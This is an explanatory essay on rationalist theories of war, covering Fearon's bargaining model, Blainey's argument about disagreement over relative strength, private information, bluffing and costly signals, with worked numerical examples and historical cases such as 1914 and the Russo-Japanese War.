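# Mutual optimism, private information and rationalist explanations of war

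## Why war between rational states needs explaining

Rationalist explanations of war explain how two states can end up fighting even though the leaders on both sides weigh the costs of fighting. Most of them treat war as failed bargaining. Two states want the same territory, or want some question settled in opposite ways, and they fight because they have not agreed on terms. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this approach back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Much later work starts from the version in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

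Fearon asks why wars keep happening even though leaders know beforehand that they destroy lives and wealth. One possible answer is that leaders are irrational. Another is that the people who order wars collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks both answers matter in practice, but he sets them aside to ask whether leaders who weigh the losses and act for the state as a whole could still end up at war. He starts there because nobody can say how much irrationality contributes to war without first knowing what rational leaders would do.

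Suppose two states fight for two years and then sign a treaty that moves the border fifty miles. They could have signed the same treaty on the first day and kept the money and soldiers they lost. Economists call such an outcome inefficient ex post, meaning that, looking back, both sides could have done better. This holds even if the losses were small and the winner considers the war well worth it, because the winner would have preferred to gain the fifty miles without fighting. The exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. On Fearon's view, a war that both governments wanted needs explaining as much as any other, because something still kept them from signing the treaty early. Many historians had thought such a war needed no further explanation.

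### War as a costly lottery

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, must divide a good of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. They can agree on a division or fight. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole good. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, and both amounts are greater than zero.

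Assume for now that each side cares only about its average result. Then the value of war to each is:

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

A prefers a deal to war if its share x is larger than p − cA, and B prefers one if its own share, 1 − x, is larger than 1 − p − cB. These thresholds are the two reservation values, the least that each side will accept in a settlement. B's condition is the same as x being smaller than p + cB, so both sides prefer a deal to war for every x between p − cA and p + cB. That interval is the bargaining range. Since the costs of war, cA and cB, are both positive, its lower end is always below its upper end, and so the range is never empty.

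The range of deals that both sides prefer to war has width cA + cB, their combined cost of fighting, whatever the probability p that A would win. If each side's cost is 0.05 and the two are evenly matched, both would accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55. If p is 0.9, the range runs from 0.85 to 0.95, which is much worse for B but just as wide. So in this model the balance of strength, whether even or lopsided, cannot by itself explain a war.

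The terms cA and cB measure the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. If a war would cost each side $10 billion, the cost is 0.1 for a government that values the territory at $100 billion and 0.5 for one that values it at $20 billion. Two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

In Fearon's own illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives each of them more than that leaves both better off than fighting. Acceptable shares therefore run from $30 to $70, a range of $40, because a fight would waste two payments of $20.

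### Two answers that fall short

One common explanation of war is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce the law among them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them. Fearon accepts that anarchy makes war possible. But the two people with the $100 have no police officer over them either, and they still do better by splitting the money. To explain war by anarchy, one has to show how the lack of an authority keeps the two sides from a bargain that both would prefer, and the usual argument doesn't show this.

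Another familiar answer is that states fight when each expects the benefits to exceed the costs. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built an influential formal theory on this idea in the 1980s. But this condition is not enough to explain war, because a rational leader compares war with every settlement the other side might accept, as well as with leaving things as they are. In the $100 example, each person expects a net gain of $30 from fighting, but neither has a reason to fight because each would rather have $50.

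### What the result assumes

The bargaining range exists under three assumptions, and Fearon considers none of them especially strong.

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability p that A would win, and that both sides know this, though they may estimate it differently. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and fighting would cost each of them $20. If each is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. Smaller errors can still leave room for a deal. If each puts his own chance at 60 per cent, each holds out for $40, and both would accept any split that gives each of them between $40 and $60. At 75 per cent each wants $55, and no split satisfies both. Political scientists use the term mutual optimism for cases where the two sides' estimates of their own chance of winning add up to more than one. It rules out a deal only when the excess over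 one is greater than the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize, which is 0.4 here. Fearon adds that rational leaders who disagree like this should realize that their estimates cannot both be right, so some deal better than war must exist, even if they cannot tell which one.

Fearon also assumes that leaders have no taste for risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Risk aversion therefore widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and between two risk-averse leaders such a range would exist even if war cost nothing. A taste for gambling narrows the range. If each leader liked the gamble so much that he would turn down a sure $60 to fight, no split of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who repeatedly stakes his state and his regime. He doubts that many have existed, though he allows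 that Hitler may have been one.

Finally, the good has to be divisible. If the $100 were instead a painting worth $100 to each person, and neither had any cash, whoever went without the painting would get nothing. That is worse than the $30 he can expect from a fight, so he would fight. Of the three failures, this one looks most like a complete explanation of war, and Fearon lists it as a logically sound one.

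### Why indivisible stakes carry less weight

Fearon gives indivisibility less weight because states have many ways to compromise over a prize that is hard to divide. Most disputes involve several issues at once, and a state that loses on one can gain on another. States can also pay. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents (Baliga and Sjöström, *Causes of War*, 2024). Where neither trade nor payment works, the parties can take turns or draw lots. According to Fearon, Mafia families have apparently avoided war by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

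Fearon's hard case is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War. Two princes could physically have taken turns, with three years for the Habsburg candidate and then one for the Hohenzollern. Presumably nobody suggested this, and it would have broken too many conventions to work inside Spain. Fearon concludes that custom and domestic politics ruled out the intermediate settlements, so an explanation of the war should begin with those constraints.

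Powell points out that even when the prize cannot be divided at all, both sides would do better with a lottery that gave them the same odds as war without the fighting. In the painting example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each person and a fight is worth $30. Leaders who like risk could also gamble this way without going to war. The difficulty is that the loser may refuse to hand over the prize. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. He concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations of war instead of three.

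Some scholars disagree. Baliga and Sjöström cite Ron Hassner's work on sacred places, where each side may accept nothing short of complete control, and Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can remove any hope of compromise. They add that pride and ideology can also rule out settling the dispute by coin toss. This seems a fair limit on Powell's proof, which includes only the value of the prize and the losses from fighting for it. If citizens would regard tossing a coin for a holy city as a betrayal, agreeing to the lottery would harm their government in a way the proof leaves out. Powell's argument is convincing when the prize is merely hard to divide, but less so when people care how the dispute is settled.

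### The two mechanisms and their vocabulary

Fearon accepts two other explanations. In the first, the two sides have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If they only lacked information, they could tell each other what they know and avoid a war. But each also wants a larger share and may get it by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word. The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could not be held to it later. Anarchy does matter here, since a court with power over both states could enforce the deal. Fearon concedes that secrets and anarchy are always present in world politics, so neither can explain on its own why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Researchers can use the two mechanisms to decide what to look for, but they also need the particular circumstances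 of a dispute to explain its outcome.

Four terms recur in nearly every argument about the first mechanism. The first, *private information*, is something one side knows about its strength or resolve that the other does not. The US Army War College's *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* illustrates it with a car sale. The buyer knows the most he would pay, the dealer knows the least she would accept, and each looks for clues about the other, such as a credit score or a published price guide. In the war model, a state may have private information about p or about its own cost of fighting, and Baliga and Sjöström stress the difference. B's private cost affects only B's value for war, but a secret weapon held by B changes p, which enters both states' reservation values, so A misjudges its own value for war.

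*Resolve* is how much a side values the stakes relative to what fighting would cost it. Suppose two sisters quarrel over their grandmother's ring, and a lawyer would charge either the same fee. A sister who would spend a year in court for the ring has more resolve than one who would give up at the first bill, though her legal case may be no stronger. In the model, a resolute state has a low cA or cB.

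A fact is *common knowledge* when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) defines it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose students have all heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone has heard. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. Two governments can be in the same position as the students before anyone speaks. Both know that A has the better army, but A is unsure whether B knows this and makes its demands accordingly.

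A *common prior* is the assumption that two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. For example, two commuters who have taken the same bus for years might both expect it to be late one day in five. If one of them reads a notice about roadworks, she will raise her estimate, and they will disagree until she shows him the notice. Fearon takes this view of rational belief from the game theorist John Harsanyi. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Under a common prior, rational governments can disagree about that only if at least one of them knows something the other does not. Two general staffs might also read identical reports and reach different conclusions because wars are hard to predict. Fearon finds that entirely plausible, but he classes it as bounded rationality, the limited ability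 of real people to reason through a complex problem, which is not the kind of explanation he is looking for.

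## Disagreement about relative strength as a cause of war

Geoffrey Blainey was teaching economic history at the University of Melbourne in the late 1960s when a student leader urged him to lecture on the causes of war. He agreed on condition that the class could discuss every war except the one in Vietnam, according to Rationale Magazine's *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace* (2025). His research for the lectures became *The Causes of War*, which came out in 1973 and reached a fourth edition in 2025. For the book, Blainey studied all international wars since 1700, as Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars* (2022) notes, looking for patterns in how wars start and stop.

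Blainey's main conclusion is that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" and usually end when they come to agree about it. It follows that the likelihood of war rises and falls with the size of the disagreement.

### Blainey's argument

Blainey compares diplomacy to trade. A copper sale goes ahead if the buyer's highest price meets the seller's lowest. Each nation in a dispute likewise has a price at which it would settle, based on how strong it thinks it is. Sharon (1996), in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War*, quotes Blainey's remark that these prices are sometimes so far apart that the two nations cannot complete a vital transaction peacefully. Blainey's prices are close to reservation values in the bargaining model.

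Blainey also argues that a clear preponderance of power favours peace more than a balance does. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range is equally wide whether or not the two sides are evenly matched, so a preponderance should make no difference. Blainey attributes the difference to what the two sides believe. A plainly weaker side usually knows it is weaker and gives way, but when the two are close in strength, each can more easily convince itself that it would win.

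A Hoover Institution review of the book lists seven factors that, according to Blainey, shape leaders' estimates:

- military strength, and the ability to use it in the likely theatre of war
- predictions of what outside nations would do
- perceptions of unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
- memories of the suffering in earlier wars
- perceptions of prosperity, and of whether the economy could sustain the kind of war expected
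- nationalism and ideology
- the personality and mental qualities of the leaders

Blainey argues that discord at home makes leaders less confident of winning, and so less willing to fight. He therefore rejects many historians' view that rulers start foreign wars to distract their people from trouble at home. Discord in the enemy's country makes leaders more confident and more willing to fight. After the Iranian Revolution of 1979, Saddam Hussein judged that Iran was in too much turmoil to defend its oil-rich province of Khuzestan, and he invaded in 1980. The Iranians put aside their differences and kept the province after eight years of fighting. Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, uses this case to show how a rival's temporary weakness makes leaders optimistic. Blainey also finds that wars become more likely as governments grow more hopeful about an economic recovery.

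The First World War is one of Blainey's main cases. He quotes Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, who said that Germany's rapid development had led many Germans to overestimate its strength relative to the rest of the world. Leaders also misjudged what kind of war it would be. Lehmann, in *The Paradoxes of War*, retells Blainey's account of Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who published six volumes on modern warfare in 1897 and 1898. Bloch predicted a long and murderous war in which rapid, accurate gunfire would force soldiers to dig trenches along enormous fronts, while most military experts thought an industrial war would be short. An English translation appeared in 1899, but policymakers ignored it.

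Blainey's idea of strength is broader than the probability p in the bargaining model. Allies and armies affect a state's chance of winning, but memories of past suffering affect how costly its leaders expect a war to be. The political scientists Slantchev and Tarar similarly write that a state's expectations depend on, among other things, how long the fighting would last and whether its people would endure it. In the model, two governments can therefore agree about who would win and still misjudge each other's costs.

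Sharon, a US Army major, applied Blainey's theory to the Gulf War of 1990–91 and concluded that Saddam Hussein had overestimated Iraq's power relative to the United States'. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Sharon set out to prove that it fitted a single war, and it is easy to judge the loser overconfident once the result is known. Saddam might also have expected that the United States would not fight for Kuwait, which would be a mistake about American resolve but not necessarily about who would win.

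### How much disagreement it takes

Let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and r be B's estimate of its own. Their reservation values, p − cA and r − cB, add up to more than the whole prize, leaving no deal that both would accept, when

p + r − 1 > cA + cB.

Since B thinks that A's chance is 1 − r, the left-hand side is the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chance.

Suppose each side gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning, so that their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.4. If war would bring each side losses of 0.1, each holds out for at least 0.6 of a prize of size 1. No division can give both sides that much, including the present one, so at least one side would rather fight than keep the present division. If the losses would be 0.25 each instead, each side would accept 0.45, and both believe that any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would leave them better off than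 fighting. This range is 0.1 wide, whereas it would have been 0.5 wide without the disagreement.

Disagreement about relative strength can rule out a deal even when one side expects to lose, although Blainey wrote that in most wars the leaders on both sides expected victory. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.35, B accepts that it is the underdog, but the two estimates add up to 1.25. If war costs each side 0.1, no deal is possible, because the estimates exceed one by 0.25 and the combined cost is only 0.2. At least one side must think itself the favourite, because two chances of 0.5 or less cannot add up to more than one. That side may be right. If A's true chance is 0.9, only B is mistaken, and there is still no settlement that both would accept.

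Slantchev's example of the island of Melos is close to this. In 416 BC the Athenians landed a powerful army there and demanded surrender and tribute. The Melians admitted that Athens was far stronger, but they hoped that the gods would favour a just cause and that their Spartan kin would come to help. They offered friendly neutrality, which Athens thought too little. The Spartans never came, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens' clear superiority did not prevent the war, because the Melians still rated their own chances much higher than the Athenians did.

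Misjudging the costs of war can also close the range of possible deals. Suppose war would really cost 0.25 to each of the two sides that give themselves a 0.7 chance of winning. They could settle if they knew this, but not if both expect a short war that costs each only 0.1. Bloch's warning about 1914 concerned this kind of mistake. Underestimating costs is not enough by itself, though, because two sides that agree about A's chance of winning still have a range of possible deals as long as each expects to lose something by fighting.

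Slantchev breaks the disagreement down further. Suppose A is either strong, with a high chance pH of winning, or weak, with a lower chance pL, and neither side is sure which. A believes with probability qA that it is strong, and B believes with probability qB that A is strong. A's estimate of its own chance is then pL + qA(pH − pL), and B's estimate of A's chance is pL + qB(pH − pL). Subtracting one from the other gives the gap, so no deal exists when

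(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB.

For example, A may have a new weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8 if it worked. A is 90 per cent sure that it works, and B thinks the probability is 20 per cent. Their estimates of A's chance of winning therefore differ by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which rules out a deal if the combined costs are 0.2. If the weapon could raise A's chance only from 0.6 to 0.8, the same disagreement would produce a gap of 0.14, and a deal would be possible. An untested technology that might be decisive is therefore more dangerous than one that could make only a small difference. If pH − pL is no larger than the combined costs, no disagreement about the weapon can rule out a deal. If B thinks the weapon is more likely to work than A does, B will offer more than A requires.

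The discussion so far concerns whether an acceptable deal exists, but two states can fail to reach a deal even when one exists. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay stress that war can occur without mutual optimism and that mutual optimism can occur without war.

### Where conflicting estimates come from

Blainey criticized historians who explain wars by miscalculation. He argued that at least one side misjudges its bargaining power before every war, so "miscalculation" only describes what happened. Disagreement about relative strength is open to the same criticism unless one can say what causes the disagreement. Fearon considers emotional bias, the complexity of war, and private information as possible causes.

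Emotional commitments can distort a leader's judgement. A government that has spent years telling its people that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's may come to believe it. Even dispassionate analysts can disagree because war is complex. They may all know how many tanks each army has but disagree about how tanks will fare against a new kind of missile. Slantchev gives the example of an army that trusts its offensive doctrine and faces an opponent with new defensive tactics. Each side may expect its own methods to succeed.

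Private information can lead two governments to different estimates of their chances in a war even when both reason well, because they know different facts. One government may know more than the other about its own forces and war plans, how long its people would put up with fighting, or what an ally has promised.

Fearon assumes a common prior, so he counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. By this standard, Blainey explains war by irrationality, although political scientists usually treat him as a rationalist. Fearon points out that Blainey attributes optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact" and to a process by which nations evade reality. Blainey also blames nationalist fervour, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon's reading seems right. Blainey concludes, in a passage quoted by the Hoover Institution review,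 that most leaders who took their societies to war were "excessively optimistic and impatient men". Private information also fits poorly with Blainey's story about Bloch, whose forecast had been on sale in English for fifteen years when the war began.

The source of the disagreement affects what could prevent a war. Governments that disagree because each has secrets could settle if they had a way to share them truthfully, but seeing each other's files might change very little if the disagreement comes from wishful thinking. Research on lawsuits also came to focus on private information. Early studies attributed trials to the two parties' different expectations about the verdict, and later ones traced those expectations to what each party privately knew about its own case.

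Disagreement can also start inside a government. Generals who want glory, or who fear blame for their failures, may give politicians overly optimistic assessments. Slantchev quotes H. H. Asquith, the British prime minister in 1914, who joked that the War Office had separate figures for deceiving the public, the Cabinet and itself. Officials who mislead the Cabinet keep private information from their own government, a possibility left out of models that treat each state as a single decision-maker.

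### Evidence of overconfidence

Psychologists have found that most healthy people overrate their own abilities, overestimate their control over events and underestimate the risks they face, tendencies known as positive illusions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), which uses a computer simulation to study overconfidence in war, cites research suggesting that these biases get worse in groups, organisations and states. Overconfidence can make war more likely by raising a leader's estimate of the chance of winning and lowering the expected cost. In the simulation, overconfidence could also bring advantages in conflict, which may explain why the bias persists.

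The political scientist Dominic Johnson applied research on positive illusions to international crises in *Overconfidence and War* (2004). He compared crises that ended in war, such as that of 1914, with crises that did not, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and argued that these illusions helped explain the difference. This is a fairer test than studying wars alone, which cannot show whether leaders who kept the peace were any less confident. But with only a handful of cases, many other explanations remain possible. It is also hard to tell an overconfident leader from one who took a reasonable gamble and lost.

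An experiment can avoid this last problem, because the researcher can compare what people predicted with how they did. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play the leaders of imaginary countries in conflict, after first predicting how well they would do compared with the other players. On the whole, the volunteers expected to do better than they did. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

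These results support a link between overconfidence and aggression, but they don't establish that one causes the other. A person who enjoys competition might both predict success and attack more often. The players also risked no lives and had no intelligence staff to challenge their predictions. Advisers might correct a leader's optimism, or reinforce it if they are the kind of yes-men Blainey describes.

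The players' overconfidence also does not establish that a bargaining range was missing. Predicting that one will do better than most other players is different from estimating one's chance against a particular opponent. A direct test would require both opponents' estimates of winning and the costs they expected. If each side overrates its chance by 0.05, the gap is 0.1, and a deal still exists if the combined costs exceed that. The experiment therefore makes bias a plausible source of dangerous disagreement, but it does not show how often the disagreement is large enough to rule out a settlement.

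### Experts who share the same facts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected to Fearon's treatment of disagreement. He argued that experts with the same facts still make different predictions, even when they are competent and have every reason to be right. War is at least as hard to predict as the things on which experts ordinarily disagree, so two governments could share all their secrets and still disagree about who would win. If so, rational leaders can disagree without private information, and an account that depends on it leaves out an ordinary cause of war.

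Fearon had already classed such disagreement as bounded rationality. This hardly answers Kirshner's objection that the standard of full rationality is too demanding. If no expert on any difficult subject meets that standard, calling experts less than fully rational reflects how rationality is defined and does little to explain why states fight.

A better reply to Kirshner is that discovering the disagreement should make experts doubt their own estimates. Suppose two analysts have read the same reports, and one puts A's chance of winning at 0.7 while the other puts it at 0.3. An analyst who has no grounds to think that the other reasons less well should wonder whether she has made a mistake herself. If both do this, their estimates should move closer together. Kirshner can answer that real experts often stick to their views after hearing the other side. Whether they can do so rationally depends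 partly on whether rational people may start from different prior beliefs.

If the combined costs of war are 0.2, a deal is impossible only when the two governments' estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Experts who study two familiar armies may rarely disagree by that much. They could easily do so over a weapon that nobody has used in battle, because the facts they share are little evidence of how well it would work. Kirshner's objection is strongest in such cases. Exchanging secrets could still bring the two governments' estimates closer, but might not bring them close enough for a deal.

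## Private information and the incentive to bluff

Two governments that disagree because each has private information would both gain from sharing it. Fearon argues that explaining why they fight requires showing what stops them from sharing it. His answer is that each wants a larger share of what is in dispute as well as peace, and so has a reason to mislead the other.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

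A state gets better terms if its rivals overestimate its strength or resolve. A weak state therefore has a reason to boast about its army, and a state that cares little about a province has a reason to call it sacred. Exaggeration can also help in later disputes. A leader who gives way once may invite demands from other states, so he may fight over something that isn't worth a war. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Fearon adds that a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

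States also have reasons to hide their strength. Governments rarely publish their war plans because an enemy that knew them could prepare for them. A government may also conceal its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

If states only had reasons to exaggerate their strength, a strong state could often prove its strength by inviting the rival's officers to watch its new missile hit the target. A weak state could not do this, so the rival would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But a strong state may also refuse, because the demonstration would reveal information the rival could use in a war.

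Suppose B has a 0.7 chance of winning with a surprise attack, but only a 0.5 chance if A knows the plan and prepares for it. War would cost B 0.1 of the prize, so B expects 0.6 from war if the plan stays secret and 0.4 if A learns it. If B revealed the plan to show its strength, A would have to offer B only 0.4. B does better by keeping the secret, even if A then underestimates it and B has to fight.

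### Asking for more at the risk of war

Fearon studies the effect of private information with a simple game. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. If A knew everything about B, A would offer exactly B's reservation value, and there would be no war.

Now suppose that A doesn't know how strong B is. B would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B therefore accepts nothing below 0.6, and a weak B accepts nothing below 0.3. B's present share is less than 0.3, so B would rather fight than keep it even if it is weak, and A has to offer more to avoid war.

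Only two offers make sense for A. It can offer 0.6, which B always accepts, or 0.3, which only a weak B accepts. An offer between the two gives a weak B more than it needs and still leads to war with a strong one. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B is strong.

| A's offer to B | A's result if B is weak | A's result if B is strong | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 (deal) | 0.4 (deal) | 0.4 |
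| 0.3 | 0.7 (deal) | 0.2 (war) | 0.7 − 0.5q |

The 0.2 is A's 0.3 chance of beating a strong B, minus the 0.1 cost of war. The low offer is at least as good for A as the high one when 0.7 − 0.5q ≥ 0.4, so A takes the risk when it believes that the probability q that B is strong is 0.6 or less.

Political scientists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. If A asks for better terms, it raises the chance that B refuses and war follows. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 0.45 to A on average and the high one 0.4. So A makes the low offer, which carries a 50 per cent chance of war.

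This can happen even if A is not mistaken about anything. Its belief that B is strong with probability 0.5 may be exactly right, given what it can know. The war is still wasteful, because if B turns out to be strong, a deal that gave B 0.7 and A 0.3 would have left each of them 0.1 better off than fighting.

The offer of 0.3 separates a weak B from a strong one only because refusing it leads to war. If B could count on A returning with a better offer, a weak B would also refuse 0.3 and wait for 0.6.

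The threshold of 0.6 comes from comparing what A can gain and lose by making the low offer. A gains an extra 0.3 if B is weak, which is the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak one's, and loses 0.2, the combined cost of war, if B is strong. If war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would take the risk only when q was one third or less (assuming again that B's present share was too low for a weak B to tolerate). A is therefore less willing to risk war when its costs are higher, and more willing when the gap between B's possible strengths is wider.

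### When the two sides agree about strength

A can face the same gamble even when it knows exactly how strong B is. Suppose both sides agree that each has an even chance of winning, so their estimates add up to one and there is no mutual optimism. A doesn't know how much B values the prize. B's losses from fighting would be 0.05 of the value it puts on winning if it is resolute, and 0.3 if it is irresolute. A's losses would be 0.1.

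A resolute B accepts 0.45 and an irresolute B accepts 0.2. If A offers 0.45, it keeps 0.55 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is irresolute and gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war when B is resolute. On average, A does at least as well with the low offer if it believes that B is resolute with probability 0.625 or less.

Fearon uses this kind of case against Blainey, who thought that states are very unlikely to fight if they agree about their relative strength. Many familiar explanations of wars are about resolve. On one such account, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend South Korea in 1950, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend North Korea.

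Fearon also proves the point for a whole range of possible costs. Let x be the share that A demands for itself, p A's chance of winning, and H(z) the probability that war would cost B less than z. B fights if its cost is less than x − p, so A's average result is

H(x − p) × (p − cA) + [1 − H(x − p)] × x.

A's expected payoff from a demand is the sum of what A gets from war, weighted by the chance that B fights, and what A gets from a deal, weighted by the chance that B accepts. A higher demand makes the deal better for A but makes B less likely to accept it.

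For example, suppose p is 0.5 and A thinks B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.4. If war costs A 0.1, A does best by demanding 0.65. B then fights if its cost is below 0.15, and the probability of that is 37.5 per cent. As A's cost falls towards zero, the probability of war rises towards one half. A demands no more than 0.5, and so avoids any risk of war, only if war costs it 0.4 or more. Fearon shows that, for a broad set of beliefs about B's cost, some risk of war remains whenever A's cost is low enough.

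### Why cheap talk changes nothing

In these games B cannot communicate before A makes its offer, so Fearon adds a stage in which B can announce anything about its strength or vital interests. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it does not itself lower B's payoff, whether it is true or false.

In the earlier example, B is either strong or weak. Suppose A plans to offer 0.6 if B claims to be strong and 0.3 if B admits to being weak. A weak B gains 0.3 by claiming to be strong, so both kinds of B make the same claim. A learns nothing from it and makes the same offer it would have made without it.

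Fearon's proof covers any number of possible costs and announcements. Its main steps are:

1. Suppose that one announcement would lead A to offer B 0.5 and another would lead it to offer 0.4.
2. A never makes an offer that B is certain to refuse. It could always offer B a share equal to B's chance of winning, which B would accept because fighting is costly.
3. So at least one kind of B that makes the second announcement must be willing to accept 0.4.
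4. But that B could get 0.5 by making the first announcement instead, so it would switch. Only a B that refuses 0.4 would still make the second announcement, which contradicts step 3.

A therefore makes the same offer whatever B announces. Fearon shows that A would have made this offer even if B had said nothing, so B's announcement doesn't change the risk of war. The proof assumes that A doesn't choose its offer at random. Fearon suspects that the result holds without this assumption, but he could not prove it.

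A government that knows its rivals have an incentive to bluff may ignore a sincere warning, as Germany's leaders did with Russia's in July 1914.

The proof concerns a single encounter in which words have no consequences, but real diplomacy is often different. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, reviews several ways in which words alone can carry some information. Anne Sartori argues that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to persuade others later, so states have a reason to save their threats for disputes that matter. According to Robert Trager, looking hostile can harm a state, so it is less tempted to claim resolve falsely.

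Lindsey suggests that leaders can gain credibility by appointing an ambassador who sympathizes with the host country. Such an ambassador will refuse to pass on some threats when her leader is not prepared to act. The host government can then take the threats she does deliver more seriously. In Lindsey's model, though, leaders never choose an ambassador so sympathetic that the risk of conflict disappears, because they also want her to win concessions.

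These arguments weaken the claim that talk is useless, but they support Fearon's reasoning about why talk is hard to believe. In Sartori's and Trager's arguments, a false claim harms the state that makes it, and in Lindsey's, someone other than the leader decides whether to make one.

### Costly signals and the danger they bring

A costly signal is an action that a weaker or less resolute state would find too expensive or dangerous to copy. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if he broke them.

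Spending money is not always enough. To see why, keep the B that is either strong or weak, but suppose that A shares the gain from avoiding war equally once it knows which B it faces. That gain is 0.2, so a strong B gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.4. (If A offered a strong B only 0.6, B would gain nothing by proving its strength, since it could get as much by fighting.)

A weak B gains 0.3 by passing for strong, so a display has to cost at least 0.3 to deter it from bluffing. But a strong B will pay at most 0.1 for the display, because it can get 0.6 from war. A display that costs both kinds of B the same therefore cannot reveal which one A is facing. A display could still work if it cost a strong state much less, as building advanced weapons may for a state that already has the engineers.

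B can show that it is strong by risking war, even when it cannot do so by spending, because a strong B minds war less than a weak one. Suppose that mobilizing leads to war with probability r and otherwise convinces A that B is strong. A weak B gets 0.7 − 0.4r on average if it mobilizes and 0.4 if it stays quiet, so it is willing to stay quiet only if r is at least 0.75. At r = 0.75, a strong B gets 0.625 on average from mobilizing, more than the 0.6 it expects from going to war immediately. A can then tell whether B is strong by whether it mobilizes, but mobilizing carries a 75 per cent chance of war.

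Whether such signals make war more likely overall depends on what A would have done without them. Suppose that A chooses between offering 0.7 and offering 0.4:

- If A thinks B is strong with probability 0.5, it does better by offering 0.4, and the risk of war is 50 per cent. If B can mobilize, only a strong B does so, and the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent.
- If A thinks B is strong with probability 0.8, it does better by offering 0.7, and there is no war. But if A has come to expect strong states to mobilize, it takes a quiet B for a weak one and offers 0.4. A strong B therefore has to mobilize, and the risk of war rises from zero to 60 per cent.

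The figures depend on the example, but they illustrate Fearon's point that a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight. Public commitments carry a similar danger. A leader who would lose office by backing down makes more believable threats, but he is also less able to back down if the other side stands firm.

Fearon suggests that states may use war itself to signal their strength. A rising state may look for a fight to show that it is stronger than others realize, and a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is still strong.

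### The Russo-Japanese War

Russia and Japan exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria for much of 1903. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. On 4 February 1904 an imperial council in Tokyo decided on war. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur four days later and won the war, which ended with a peace treaty in September 1905.

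Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Russian leaders had little wish to fight, because a war in Asia would use up resources they wanted elsewhere. But they thought Japan would not dare to attack and would have to accept less than it was asking for.

Japan's leaders were not especially confident. At the council, the chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, and only if the attack began immediately. The navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds at sea. Still, if "almost certainly" means a chance of 0.9, the two sides' estimates add up to 1.4. A deal was then possible only if they expected their combined losses from fighting to exceed 0.4 of the prize's value.

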